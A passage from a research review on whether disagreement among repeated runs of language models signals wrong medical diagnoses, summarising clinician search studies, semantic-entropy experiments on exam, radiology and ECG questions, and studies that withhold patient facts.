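But disagreement between runs is a poor substitute for the probability in Pauker and Kassirer's rule. If all ten runs put pericarditis first, their entropy is zero and triggered retrieval does not run. A doctor who also thought pericarditis most likely, but gave a clot a 5% chance, would still test for the clot because 5% is above the 1.8% threshold. Runs may also split evenly between two viral infections that are both treated with rest and fluids, and settling that disagreement would not change the patient's care.

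### Asking, waiting and consulting a colleague

When clinicians do pursue a doubt, they usually return to the patient. Vanker and Faull (2017), in *Laboratory test result interpretation for primary care doctors in South Africa*, asked doctors how they deal with uncertainty in a difficult or unusual case. Of the 552 who replied, 84% would follow up and reassess the patient, and 82% would review the history and physical findings. Also, 84% found it very useful to discuss the case with a specialist, and 74% found published guidelines useful for interpreting test results. Doctors could choose several options, so the survey does not show which they try first. Only 7% of those invited replied, and doctors who take time for such a survey may be unusually careful.

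Another common response is to wait. Russell, Boswell and colleagues (2024), in *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed*, studied recordings of 90 consultations with general practitioners (GPs) in England. One GP could not tell whether a patient's shin was red from inflammation or infection after a fall, and asked the patient to watch whether the redness spread, which would suggest infection. GPs often gave such advice, but in just over half of cases they did not say how long the patient should wait before acting on it.

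Waiting works because diseases that look alike at first may develop differently. According to *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, most primary care consultations end without a definitive diagnosis, and waiting can harm patients unless the doctor also plans what to do if the symptoms persist or worsen. The woman with chest pain could not safely wait a week to see how her symptoms developed.

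Reassessing, testing and waiting all produce case evidence. A specialist may add reference evidence by knowing more medicine, and case evidence by asking the patient a new question. Searching a guideline library supplies only reference evidence, so a system that responds to every disagreement with such a search copies one of clinicians' less typical responses.

Clinicians are also not very good at sensing when they need help. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, medical residents said whether they wanted to consult additional resources while diagnosing a case. They did in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance. A trigger for retrieval therefore doesn't have to be very accurate to match a resident's judgment about when to look something up.

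### Clinicians' answers before and after a search

Several studies have measured what happens when clinicians do search for information. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) had 75 clinicians (26 hospital doctors, 18 family practitioners and 31 clinical nurse consultants) answer questions about eight clinical scenarios, first unaided and then with an online retrieval system. Of their 600 answers, 29% were correct before the search and 50% afterward.

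After searching, 33% of the answers changed from wrong to right, 7% changed from right to wrong, and 40% stayed wrong. (These shares imply that about 54% were correct afterward instead of 50%, so they may cover a slightly different set of answers.) The nurses started with 17% correct and the family practitioners with 41%, but after the search the groups no longer differed significantly. We would expect this if the system supplied knowledge that some of them lacked. But no comparison group answered twice without searching, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions again.

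The questions also favored retrieval. *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives some of them. One, which the literature can answer directly, is whether the evidence supports putting drainage tubes in the eardrums of a child with normal hearing.

McKibbon and Fridsma (2006), in *Effectiveness of Clinician-selected Electronic Information Resources*, found almost no net benefit from searching. They asked 23 primary care physicians 23 multiple-choice questions each, then let each physician pick two to look up in any electronic sources they liked. Of these 46 answers, 18 were correct before searching and 19 afterward. Six answers changed from wrong to right and five from right to wrong.

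This design is closer to triggered retrieval, because the physicians chose which questions to search. They had answered 39% of the chosen questions correctly, compared with 43.5% of all the questions, so their initial answers to the chosen questions were only slightly more likely to be wrong. The physicians may have picked some questions out of curiosity rather than doubt, and 46 answers are too few to conclude much about either the choices or the searches.

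A larger study included the control that the other two lacked. In *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches*, McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues (2013) gave roughly 110 primary care doctors 14 yes-or-no questions about treatment. Each doctor then searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for answers to four of the questions. The researchers chose these four, usually two that the doctor had answered correctly and two wrongly, without revealing which were which. After searching, the doctors answered all 14 questions again.

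After searching, doctors corrected 84 of 218 wrong answers (39%) and changed 41 of 222 right answers to wrong ones (18%). On questions they answered again without searching, they corrected 10% of the wrong answers and changed 6% of the right answers to wrong ones. Most of the changes after searching were therefore due to the search rather than to reconsidering the question.

At these rates, searching breaks even when about 32% of the initial answers are wrong. The doctors initially got 38% of all their answers wrong, so if the same rates held, searching for every question would have raised their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. The gain in the study was about 10 points because, by design, half of the searched answers were initially wrong. Doctors would therefore also benefit from a trigger that reliably picked out wrong answers.

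| Study | Answers searched | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbrook and colleagues | 600 | 29% | 50% | 33% | 7% |
| McKibbon and Fridsma | 46 | 39% | 41% | 13% | 11% |
| McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues | 440 | 50% | 60% | 19% | 9% |

The last two columns are shares of all the searched answers, so they depend on how many answers were right before the search. The studies also used different questions and sources, and the source can matter a lot. In the trial *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource*, 59 clinicians had about six times the odds of answering correctly when they used a resource built by their own institution instead of other websites.

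Searching can also make clinicians less unsure without reducing their errors. In *Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?*, 33 residents took a test on which they could answer "unsure". With Google, correct answers rose from 32% to 59% and "unsure" answers fell from 40% to 8%, but wrong answers rose from 28% to 33%. If retrieval affects a model in the same way, its runs may agree more afterward partly because more of them give the same wrong answer.

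These studies all mainly tested medical knowledge. *Impact of an online reference system* is closer to diagnosis, because four readers used an online reference to identify rare or atypical abdominal tumors and other lesions. The share of cases in which each reader gave the correct diagnosis, or a correct differential, rose by 0, 3, 6 and 15 percentage points. Only the 15-point gain was statistically significant, and that reader had started with the highest score, so the reference did not mainly help those who knew least.

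### Disagreement between doctors as a sign of error

Doctors often disagree. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of referral and final diagnoses for about 280 patients, in which the two matched exactly in only 12% of cases and differed significantly in 21%. If two doctors' diagnoses for a patient cannot both be true, at least one doctor is wrong. It is less obvious whether the majority opinion is more likely to be wrong when a group of doctors is divided.

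Raghu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that it is. They worked with photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For each photograph, they calculated the chance that two randomly chosen grades would differ,

1 − Σp(k)²,

where p(k) is the share of doctors who gave grade k. They then trained a neural network to predict from the photograph alone whether this disagreement would be high, so that a hospital could send the doubtful cases for a second opinion.

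They tested the network on a separate set of photographs, most of which had more than ten grades, generally from specialists. Each photograph also had an adjudicated grade, which three doctors agreed on after grading it separately and discussing it. The network's score predicted whether the majority grade would differ from the adjudicated one with an AUROC of 0.81. Since the network was trained only to predict disagreement, this suggests that the majority grade is more likely to be wrong when doctors disagree about a photograph.

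The evidence is indirect because the researchers tested predicted disagreement, not the actual spread of the specialists' grades. The adjudicated grade is also an opinion, so an error that all three adjudicators shared would count as correct. And disagreement does not always mean that a photograph is abnormal or the usual grade is wrong. In one pair, the doctors all gave one photograph grade 1 and disagreed widely on the other, but the adjudicators gave both grade 1.

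Raghu and colleagues also tried a method closer to semantic entropy. They trained a network to predict the probability of each grade and measured how spread out those probabilities were. This method did slightly worse, with an AUROC of at most 0.79 on the same task. They proved that it can overestimate disagreement when the doctors know things about a patient that the network does not.

Suppose 100 patients have identical emergency notes, none of which mentions surgery. Half had a recent operation, and every doctor who talks to them diagnoses a clot. The other half did not, and every doctor diagnoses pericarditis. The doctors never disagree, but a model that reads only the notes can do no better than give each diagnosis a 50% probability, so two of its runs will disagree half the time.

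In the proof, the overestimate is a sum of variances, one for each diagnosis. Each is the variance of the doctors' probability for that diagnosis across patients the model can't distinguish. Here that probability is 1 for half the patients and 0 for the rest, so each of the two diagnoses has a variance of 0.25, and the total is 0.5.

So a model's answers can vary because it lacks evidence about the case, even when a doctor who has the facts would find the case easy. The second of the three claims depends on this.

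### Pooling opinions, and why runs are not second opinions

Getting several opinions can correct errors as well as reveal them. Suppose nine doctors are each right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. But now suppose that 20% of cases mislead all nine doctors, and that on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each doctor is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right in just under 80% of cases. Adding more doctors who are misled by the same cases cannot raise that above 80%, and the doctors don't disagree on those cases, so they get no warning of the error.

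Real doctors do make the same mistakes as each other. McKibbon, Lokker and colleagues asked doctors whether a low dose of hydrochlorothiazide is a suitable first drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer was no, but of the 67 doctors who answered twice without searching for the answer, 53 were wrong both times, so a vote among them would have confirmed the mistake.

Runs of one model probably share more errors than doctors do, because every run uses the same parameters and reads the same prompt, whereas doctors have trained in different places and seen different patients. Ten runs are therefore more like asking one doctor ten times than asking ten doctors, and a mistake built into the parameters can appear in all ten as a stable error. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that another company's model would be a better candidate for a second opinion.

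The contrast is weaker for some tasks than for others. Raghu and colleagues cite a study of tuberculosis in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. A radiologist's second reading of an X-ray may therefore differ from the first almost as often as a colleague's would. But when doctors answered one of the treatment questions again without searching, they repeated about 90% of their wrong answers, probably partly because they remembered what they had just said. Separate runs of a model can't remember each other's answers.

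A second doctor can examine the woman again and might learn about her knee operation, while another run of the model has only the note. Doctors who disagree can also explain their reasons and change their minds, as the adjudicators of the eye photographs did. Separate runs don't share reasoning unless someone builds a system to pass it between them.

Runs do have a practical advantage, because a hospital can collect ten of them for every patient, which it could never do with specialists' opinions. One extra opinion is also a noisy guide to how hard a case is. Raghu and colleagues ranked the eye photographs by how far the doctors' grades fell from the adjudicated grade, and checked how well a few doctors could reproduce the full panel's ranking. The correlation was 0.46 with two doctors and 0.73 with six. The network's correlation was 0.68 using the photograph alone, about the same as with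 five doctors. The comparison favored the doctors, since their rankings used the adjudicated grade, which a hospital would not have when deciding whom to send for a second opinion.

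## Repeated-run experiments: does disagreement predict a wrong diagnosis?

The direct way to test whether disagreement predicts error is to run one model several times on each of many cases, grade its answers, and check whether it is wrong more often on the cases where its runs disagree. Most such experiments have found that it is, though the strength of the link depends on the model and the type of question. Other studies have compared models and found that the most consistent is not the most accurate. The two findings are compatible because comparing models doesn't show which of a single model's answers are wrong.

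### Exam questions and case reports

An early experiment tested 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Testoni and Calixto (2025) later set out to improve on it in *Mind the Gap*. The original researchers took 418 questions from a medical licensing exam and removed the answer options, so the models had to come up with their own answers. They added 200 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine and 105 cases inspired by hospital patients. Each model answered each question 15 times, and physicians graded the answers. GPT-4 was right on 69% of the exam questions but only 32% of the journal's cases.

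The researchers measured agreement in two ways. GPT-4 counted how many of the 15 answers matched the most common one, and software converted each answer into a vector and measured how close the vectors were. On diagnosis questions, the AUROC was 0.77 for GPT-3.5, 0.79 for GPT-4, 0.77 for Llama 2 and 0.68 for Llama 3. These figures slightly overstate performance because each is the best result from several versions of the measure. On treatment questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.75.

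Counting matching answers gave better calibration than comparing vectors. If 12 of 15 answers matched, clinicians could reasonably give the most common answer very roughly an 80% chance of being right. The vector scores nearly all fell between 0.8 and 1, so clinicians could not read them as probabilities.

The researchers also had each model reread its answer and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The stated confidence was consistently too high. It usually separated right answers from wrong ones less well than agreement did, although it did better for Llama 3's diagnoses. Newer models are still overconfident to varying degrees. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* reports that Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration.

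Agreement can also help decide when to withhold an answer. In a 2023 experiment described in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Google's Flan-PaLM answered each exam question 41 times, and the researchers withheld its answer if too few of the 41 matched. When they withheld 45% of the answers, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%. Withholding answers benefits patients only if something else, such as a doctor or a retrieval system, does better on the withheld questions.

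Even in stronger models, agreement between repeated answers can overstate the chance of being right. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes clinical questions on which OpenAI's o1, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 all had low accuracy, yet their repeated answers agreed more than that accuracy justified. The models were poorly calibrated, but the answers that varied may still have been the ones most likely to be wrong. A hospital could perhaps use disagreement as a trigger on such questions, but it should not treat 90% agreement as a 90% chance of being right.

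### A conflicting result with GPT-4

Shyr and colleagues found little connection between consistency and accuracy, although they also used GPT-4 and questions from the same exam. They ran the model 100 times on each of 518 questions with each of five prompts, which asked for different styles of reasoning. For each question, they scored how similar the responses were in meaning and how concentrated the model's probabilities were on a few possible next tokens.

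With four of the prompts, these scores did not differ significantly between the questions GPT-4 got right and those it got wrong. The exception was a prompt that asked the model to reason intuitively from symptoms, signs and lab results. With that prompt, GPT-4's token probabilities were more concentrated when it answered correctly.

The design could have hidden a real connection between disagreement and wrong diagnoses. The similarity score covered the whole response, including the reasoning, so two responses may score as very similar even though their diagnoses conflict. For example, both might discuss the same chest pain, fast pulse and raised troponin at length before one names pulmonary embolism and the other names pericarditis. The right-or-wrong labels also came from an earlier study, in which physicians graded a separate set of GPT-4's answers. If GPT-4's diagnosis for a question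 varies, the graded answer may differ from most of the 100 new ones.

For these reasons, the result is weak evidence that conflicting diagnoses fail to predict error, and better evidence that the choice of measure matters. A hospital that compared whole responses could miss a warning that comparing only the diagnoses would give.

### Differences between specialties

Testoni and Calixto tested ten openly available models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The researchers grouped the answers by the option chosen and calculated semantic entropy from the groups, so they did not need to decide whether two diagnosis names meant the same thing.

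At temperature 1, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral 7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, and eight of the ten models scored at least 0.78. Semantic entropy did better overall than the models' token probabilities or stated confidence. These figures are hard to compare with those from open-ended cases, because a multiple-choice question always includes the right answer and allows only three wrong ones.

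More accurate models did not reliably have a higher AUROC. Llama 3.2 3B got 42% of the questions right but had an AUROC of 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that got 84% right. One explanation is that a larger share of a strong model's errors are stable, as Tan and colleagues found with larger models. This is only a tendency, since Mistral 7B was also inaccurate but had the lowest AUROC.

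In a separate test of three OpenAI models, the researchers called the AUROC results "surprisingly poor". GPT-4.1 got about 89% of the questions right in most specialties. Its AUROC was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.84 in pediatrics, but only about 0.75 in gastroenterology, neurology and obstetrics. In speech-language pathology, where every model's accuracy was close to chance, its AUROC was no better than guessing.

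Some of the variation between specialties may be noise. Each of the six more common specialties had 145 questions, and GPT-4.1 made only about 14 to 18 errors in each. An AUROC based on so few errors can easily be off by 0.1.

The models did worst on questions about procedures and operations. Semantic entropy generally separated right answers from wrong ones less well on the types of question where the models did worse, so the signal for triggering retrieval is weaker where the models most need help.

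Testoni and Calixto also used repeated answers to build short lists of options, a little like a differential diagnosis. They drew 20 answers to each question and kept every option that came up often enough. They set the cutoff on a separate set of questions, aiming for lists that would include the right answer 90% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-70B's lists averaged 1.18 options and included the right answer 93.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's lists averaged 1.08 options and included it only 85.5% of the time, so a doctor who read every option would still not see the right answer for about one question in seven.

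Repeated runs may not always be necessary. For the two reasoning models, the researchers counted the tokens, the questions and the uses of "Wait" in each model's reasoning. They trained a simple formula on these three counts, using 40% of the questions the models had answered. On the rest, the formula used a single run per question and predicted errors nearly as well as semantic entropy did. Longer reasoning was associated with errors in both models. But "Wait" was associated with errors in DeepSeek-R1-70B and with right answers in s1.1-32B, so a hospital would have to refit the formula for each model.

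### Radiology images

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) applied the method to medical images in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*. Of their 706 questions, each about one image, 500 came from a public test and asked about the type of scan, the plane of the image, the organ shown or the abnormality. The other 206 were hospital cases in which the model had to give a diagnosis. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times at temperature 1, and the researchers calculated semantic entropy from those answers. Each model also answered each question once at temperature 0.1, and the researchers graded that answer.

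The researchers then discarded every question with an entropy above 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all 706 questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. For GPT-4.1, the paper reports a rise from 54.8% to 63.8%, with 499 questions remaining. The 63.8% appears to be a mistake for 68.3%, which matches both the 13.5-percentage-point gain reported in the paper and the results for the two sets of questions.

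The percentages can be converted into counts of right and wrong answers, using 68.3% for GPT-4.1.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 334 kept | 255 | 79 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 372 discarded | 110 | 262 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 499 kept | 341 | 158 | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 207 discarded | 46 | 161 | 78% |

For both models, high entropy clearly predicted error. The filter caught 77% of GPT-4o's wrong answers but only 50% of GPT-4.1's, because GPT-4.1's answers varied less. GPT-4.1 is the newer and slightly more accurate model.

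Not all of those errors were stable. Wienholt and colleagues used base-10 logarithms, so a threshold of 0.3 is fairly lenient. If nine of the 15 answers name one condition and six name another, the entropy is 0.29 and the question isn't flagged. A hospital could catch more errors by lowering the threshold, but it would also flag more correct answers.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from discarding the harder types of question. Questions about the type of scan, the plane or the organ made up 53% of the full set but 88% of those that GPT-4o kept. If its accuracy on each type had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised its overall accuracy from 51.7% to about 69%. A hospital that asked only for diagnoses would not get this part of the benefit.

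The filter helped much less on the questions closest to diagnosis. GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 12.8% of the 125 questions that asked it to identify an abnormality. Filtering left 31 of these questions, of which it got three right (9.7%). GPT-4o did better after filtering, with four right out of 11, but the filter had discarded the other 114 questions. On the hospital cases, filtering raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 34.5% to 45.2%, so more than half of the remaining diagnoses were still wrong.

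Wienholt and colleagues also give an example of a stable error, in which GPT-4o wrongly answered "Noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of zero. They warn that a radiologist should still check answers that pass the filter.

The method cost about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o. Generating the 15 answers cost only $0.11, and most of the rest went to comparing them with one another to decide which meant the same. Counting identical diagnoses from a fixed list would avoid most of the comparison cost.

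### When the most consistent model is not the most accurate

Triggered retrieval depends on whether a model is wrong more often when its runs disagree, which can't be determined by comparing different models' averages. Suppose a hospital tests two models on the same cases. Model A's runs disagree on 5% of cases, and 30% of its answers are wrong. Model B's runs disagree on 30% of cases, but only 15% of its answers are wrong. Model A is more consistent but less accurate. Disagreement could still be a good warning within each model. For example, Model B might be wrong 40% of the time when its runs disagree and 4% of the time when they agree.

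Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, showed 13 electrocardiograms to five models, five times each, and asked about features such as the rhythm and the width of the waves. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when runs agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 was the most accurate model, at 64.9%, and the least consistent, with an average kappa of 0.03. Claude Opus 4.6 was the least accurate, at 52.3%, and the most consistent, at 0.73.

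The contrast is less striking than it looks. Most of the electrocardiograms were normal, so giving the most common answer to every question would have scored 75.6%, well above all five models. With only 13 electrocardiograms, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 24 percentage points either way, so a different set could easily change the models' ranking.

Kappa can also be misleading when one answer is very common. Suppose a model ignores the image and randomly calls the rhythm regular in 90% of its runs. Two runs will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but that is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the low values, especially for rhythm.

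In a similar study, *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Güler, Grieb and colleagues (2026) showed four models X-rays of 65 broken hands, five times each. Mistral Medium 3.1 was the most consistent, with a kappa of 0.88, but it was right only 38.5% of the time. A model that always answered "no fracture" would have been perfectly consistent and always wrong, because every hand had a fracture.

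GPT-5 Pro was the most accurate, at 64.3%. It identified the fracture correctly in all five runs for 30 of the hands, in some runs for 21, and in none for 14, so about 60% of its wrong answers came from the 14 hands it never got right. Güler and colleagues counted right and wrong answers but did not track whether the same wrong answer recurred. If GPT-5 Pro repeated the same wrong answer for each of those 14 hands, it was wrong on 32% of the hands where its runs agreed, compared with 44% of its answers for the other 21. Disagreement would then be only a weak sign of a wrong diagnosis. It would be a stronger sign if the wrong answers for some of the 14 hands varied.

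Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, studied another kind of consistency, whether a model agrees with itself when it checks its own work. For example, they asked a model to write an example of a concept and then asked it whether the example was valid. They ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared the results with how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection of physician-confirmed medical errors.

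More self-consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on medical exam questions. In their statistical model, an increase of 0.2 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. However, the relationship was much weaker without one of the 12 tests, which measured whether a model would write and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could look consistent on such tests and also miss mistakes.

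The pattern also held only between models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared medical concepts within a model, its consistency on a concept did not predict how often it made mistakes about that concept (p = 0.66). Their study is a good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone. It provides little evidence about triggered retrieval, which compares cases within one model and relies on repeated answers rather than self-checking.

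### Changing the prompt instead of repeating it

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) argue that common methods for detecting errors actually detect inconsistency. They tested 16 older open models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, on multiple-choice questions. They varied each prompt in ways that should not affect the answer, such as changing the order of the options, rather than repeating the same prompt.

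On the medical question set Med-HALT, reordering the answer options hardly changed a model's overall accuracy but often changed its individual answers. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% right and changed its answer on 61% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct was almost exactly as accurate but changed its answer on only 31%. Llama 3 therefore gave the same wrong answer across prompts on more questions.

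One question described a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain whose doctors were testing for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different drugs depending on the order of the options. Llama 3 8B Instruct always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. Checking for disagreement could have caught the first model's error but not the second's.

The researchers then tested four methods of detecting errors, including one based on agreement between repeated answers. For each of the 16 models, they compared each method's average scores for right and wrong answers. They also compared its average scores for answers that stayed the same across prompts and answers that changed. On TruthfulQA, a question set built around popular misconceptions, all four methods separated stable answers from changing ones, but none significantly separated right from wrong. We should expect this when many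 of the errors are misconceptions that a model repeats every time.

The results were more favorable on the medical questions in Med-HALT, where three of the four methods, including the one based on agreement, also separated right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that inconsistency can predict error on medical questions, at least for the models Ganesh and colleagues tested. Their test does not show how strongly, because it compares averages and does not measure how well a method ranks individual answers. They acknowledge that the methods may predict errors better than the test suggests.

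Varying the prompt can reveal uncertainty that a model's stated confidence does not. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) reports that many models kept nearly the same confidence even when rewording a question changed their answers. A hospital could therefore reword a case for each run instead of repeating it exactly, but it would have to check that the medical facts stayed the same.

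### The newest models

Much less is known about the best current models. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, tested several of them on 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital. Xia rewrote each case in six styles, such as anxious, very polite or full of dialect words, and ran every version three times at temperature 0. The table shows how often all three runs gave the same leading diagnosis, and the range of accuracy across the six styles for the cases in Chinese.

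| Model | Same diagnosis in all three runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.1% | 97.9–99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 97.5–98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 92.0% | 96.7–97.8% |
| Qwen4-Max | 83.5% | 93.0–95.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.8% | 91.3–94.0% |

Here the more consistent models were also the more accurate ones, the reverse of what Stelling and colleagues found. Three other models, all less accurate than those in the table, gave the same diagnosis in all three runs on only 18% to 58% of cases. More consistent models can evidently be either more or less accurate, depending on the task and the models chosen.

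The styles made little difference to accuracy, so these models seem less sensitive to wording than the older ones that Ganesh and colleagues tested. However, the cases were probably easy, because they covered 35 common conditions and Xia included only complete records with a definite diagnosis. The same models' diagnoses might also disagree more often at default settings than at temperature 0.

The totals limit how well disagreement could predict a wrong answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs disagreed on 4.9% of cases, and at most 2.1% of its answers were wrong. Even if every wrong answer came from a case where the runs disagreed, only about 43% of the answers in those cases would be wrong. The limit is also about 43% for GPT-6.2 Sol, whose runs disagreed much more often. An error rate that high could still justify retrieval, since the break-even rate can be 20% or lower. But if every error were repeated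 in all runs of the same case, every answer in the cases with disagreement would be right, and retrieval could only do harm there.

We can't tell from the totals which of these possibilities is right. Even with a full list of the errors, 400 cases would be too few to measure the AUROC well, since an error rate of 2% produces only about eight wrong diagnoses. Testing whether disagreement predicts wrong diagnoses in the newest models will require thousands of ordinary cases, or a smaller set of cases hard enough that these models get many of them wrong.

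## Experiments that withhold patient information

The second claim is that the errors a model makes when its runs disagree come from missing evidence. This is easiest to test on cases where every fact is known. Researchers can hide some of the facts and run the model again. If the claim is right, the model should be wrong more often and its runs should disagree more. Jarrett and colleagues' cholangitis case, which GPT-4o could solve only with the examination findings, was a small test of the effect on accuracy. Larger experiments have confirmed that missing patient facts cause errors. There is much less evidence that missing facts cause disagreement, because most researchers recorded only accuracy or confidence.

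### The effect on accuracy

In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) took 469 cases from three collections, including medical exam questions and a New England Journal of Medicine quiz. They sorted the facts in each case into six categories: symptoms, social history, past medical history, physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. They then hid one category at a time from Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without the laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the examination. When they hid all six categories, accuracy fell by about 29 points. The changes in error rates they report imply that it fell from roughly 46% to 17%.

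They also let the model ask questions of a second model, which played a patient and had the full record. Ordinary questioning, in which the model asked whatever seemed useful, brought accuracy back to about 37%. MedClarify, their system for choosing questions, brought it to about 43%, close to the level with complete cases. Most of the recovery therefore came from asking questions at all. Choosing them well mattered more when only the imaging was missing. In that setting, MedClarify gained 23.7 points over asking nothing on the journal's cases, while ordinary questioning gained only about 1.

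One case involved a 50-year-old man with severe pain in the lower chest. In ordinary questioning, the model asked mostly about the heart and lungs and settled on acute coronary syndrome. With MedClarify, it also asked whether the pain spread to the back and whether the man had drunk alcohol, and it correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

MedClarify gives each possible diagnosis a confidence score and calculates the entropy of the list. Closely related diagnoses add less to the entropy than unrelated ones. MedClarify then estimates how much the answer to each possible question would reduce the entropy on average, and asks the question with the largest expected reduction.

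Leaving that adjustment aside, suppose the list for the woman with chest pain gives pulmonary embolism 50%, acute coronary syndrome 30% and pericarditis 20%, which has an entropy of 1.03 nats. Suppose also that leaning forward eases the pain for 80% of patients with pericarditis and 10% of the others. Asking about this would reduce the entropy by 0.19 nats on average. If 30% of patients with pulmonary embolism and 5% of the others had a recent operation, asking about operations would reduce it by only 0.06 nats on average, because most patients would say no. The system would ask about leaning forward first, although learning of her knee operation would raise the probability of pulmonary embolism from 50% to 86%.

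*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that missing facts cause errors, because its main test used only the 181 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly with all the facts. In the test, the model started with just the initial complaint and asked for one fact at a time. It was right in 33.1% of cases after three requests and 52.5% after twelve. A few of the errors may have been chance, since a model that solves a case once may not solve it again, but most must have come from missing facts.

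Ling also added one fact to cases the model had misdiagnosed. In a fixed set of 33 cases, adding the most useful missed fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding a control fact from the same case. For the third most useful fact, the difference was only 10.3 points.

Missing symptoms seem to reduce accuracy most when a model must choose between related diseases. Abbasian and colleagues withheld symptoms from 1,034 synthetic cases and tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models' leading diagnosis was in the right broad category 75% to 84% of the time, but in the right group of standard disease codes only 27% to 46% of the time. After a program asked up to five questions about the missing symptoms, the models chose the right code group 79% to 81% of the time. Having the model rephrase the original question made little difference, since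 rewording cannot recover a symptom that the patient never mentioned.

A model can also misuse a fact it has been given, and more evidence would not necessarily fix such an error. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) gave five small open models different combinations of findings and measured how strongly each model favored one diagnosis over its closest alternative. Medical reviewers examined 130 of the strongest effects and judged 11 to be invalid or based on a shortcut. All 11 were among the 20 that the researchers had flagged as possible misuse of absent findings. For example, the absence of recent travel increased support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In some influenza cases, removing findings about the skin made the models favor the correct diagnosis more strongly.

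### The effect on confidence

A model that lacks a fact could still be safe to use if its confidence fell enough to warn the doctor. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) asked five models 500 medical exam questions and concluded that confidence barely responds to missing information, but the study did not remove any patient facts.

One experiment added notes to the questions, the strongest of which was a warning that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis. With that note, GPT-5's accuracy went from 82.8% to 83.6% and its average confidence from 81% to 80%. The other models' confidence also changed little. These small changes in confidence were reasonable, because the questions still contained the same facts and the models answered them about as well as before.

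The other experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer." GPT-4o chose this option for 38% of the questions, GPT-5 for 19% and Llama 3 8B for 16%. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% when the correct option was available to 69%, but Llama 3's rose from 91% to 97%. About 83% of Llama 3's answers were wrong and highly confident, compared with 19% of GPT-5's.

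The models were clearly overconfident. But a model could detect that the right answer was not among the options and still correctly judge that the question contained enough information. The results are therefore weak evidence about how confidence changes when a patient's history or test result is missing.

In the small pilot study *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a medical model was less confident when key information was missing, and more confident on correct answers than on wrong ones. The task was deliberately narrow, so the results may not hold for ordinary cases.

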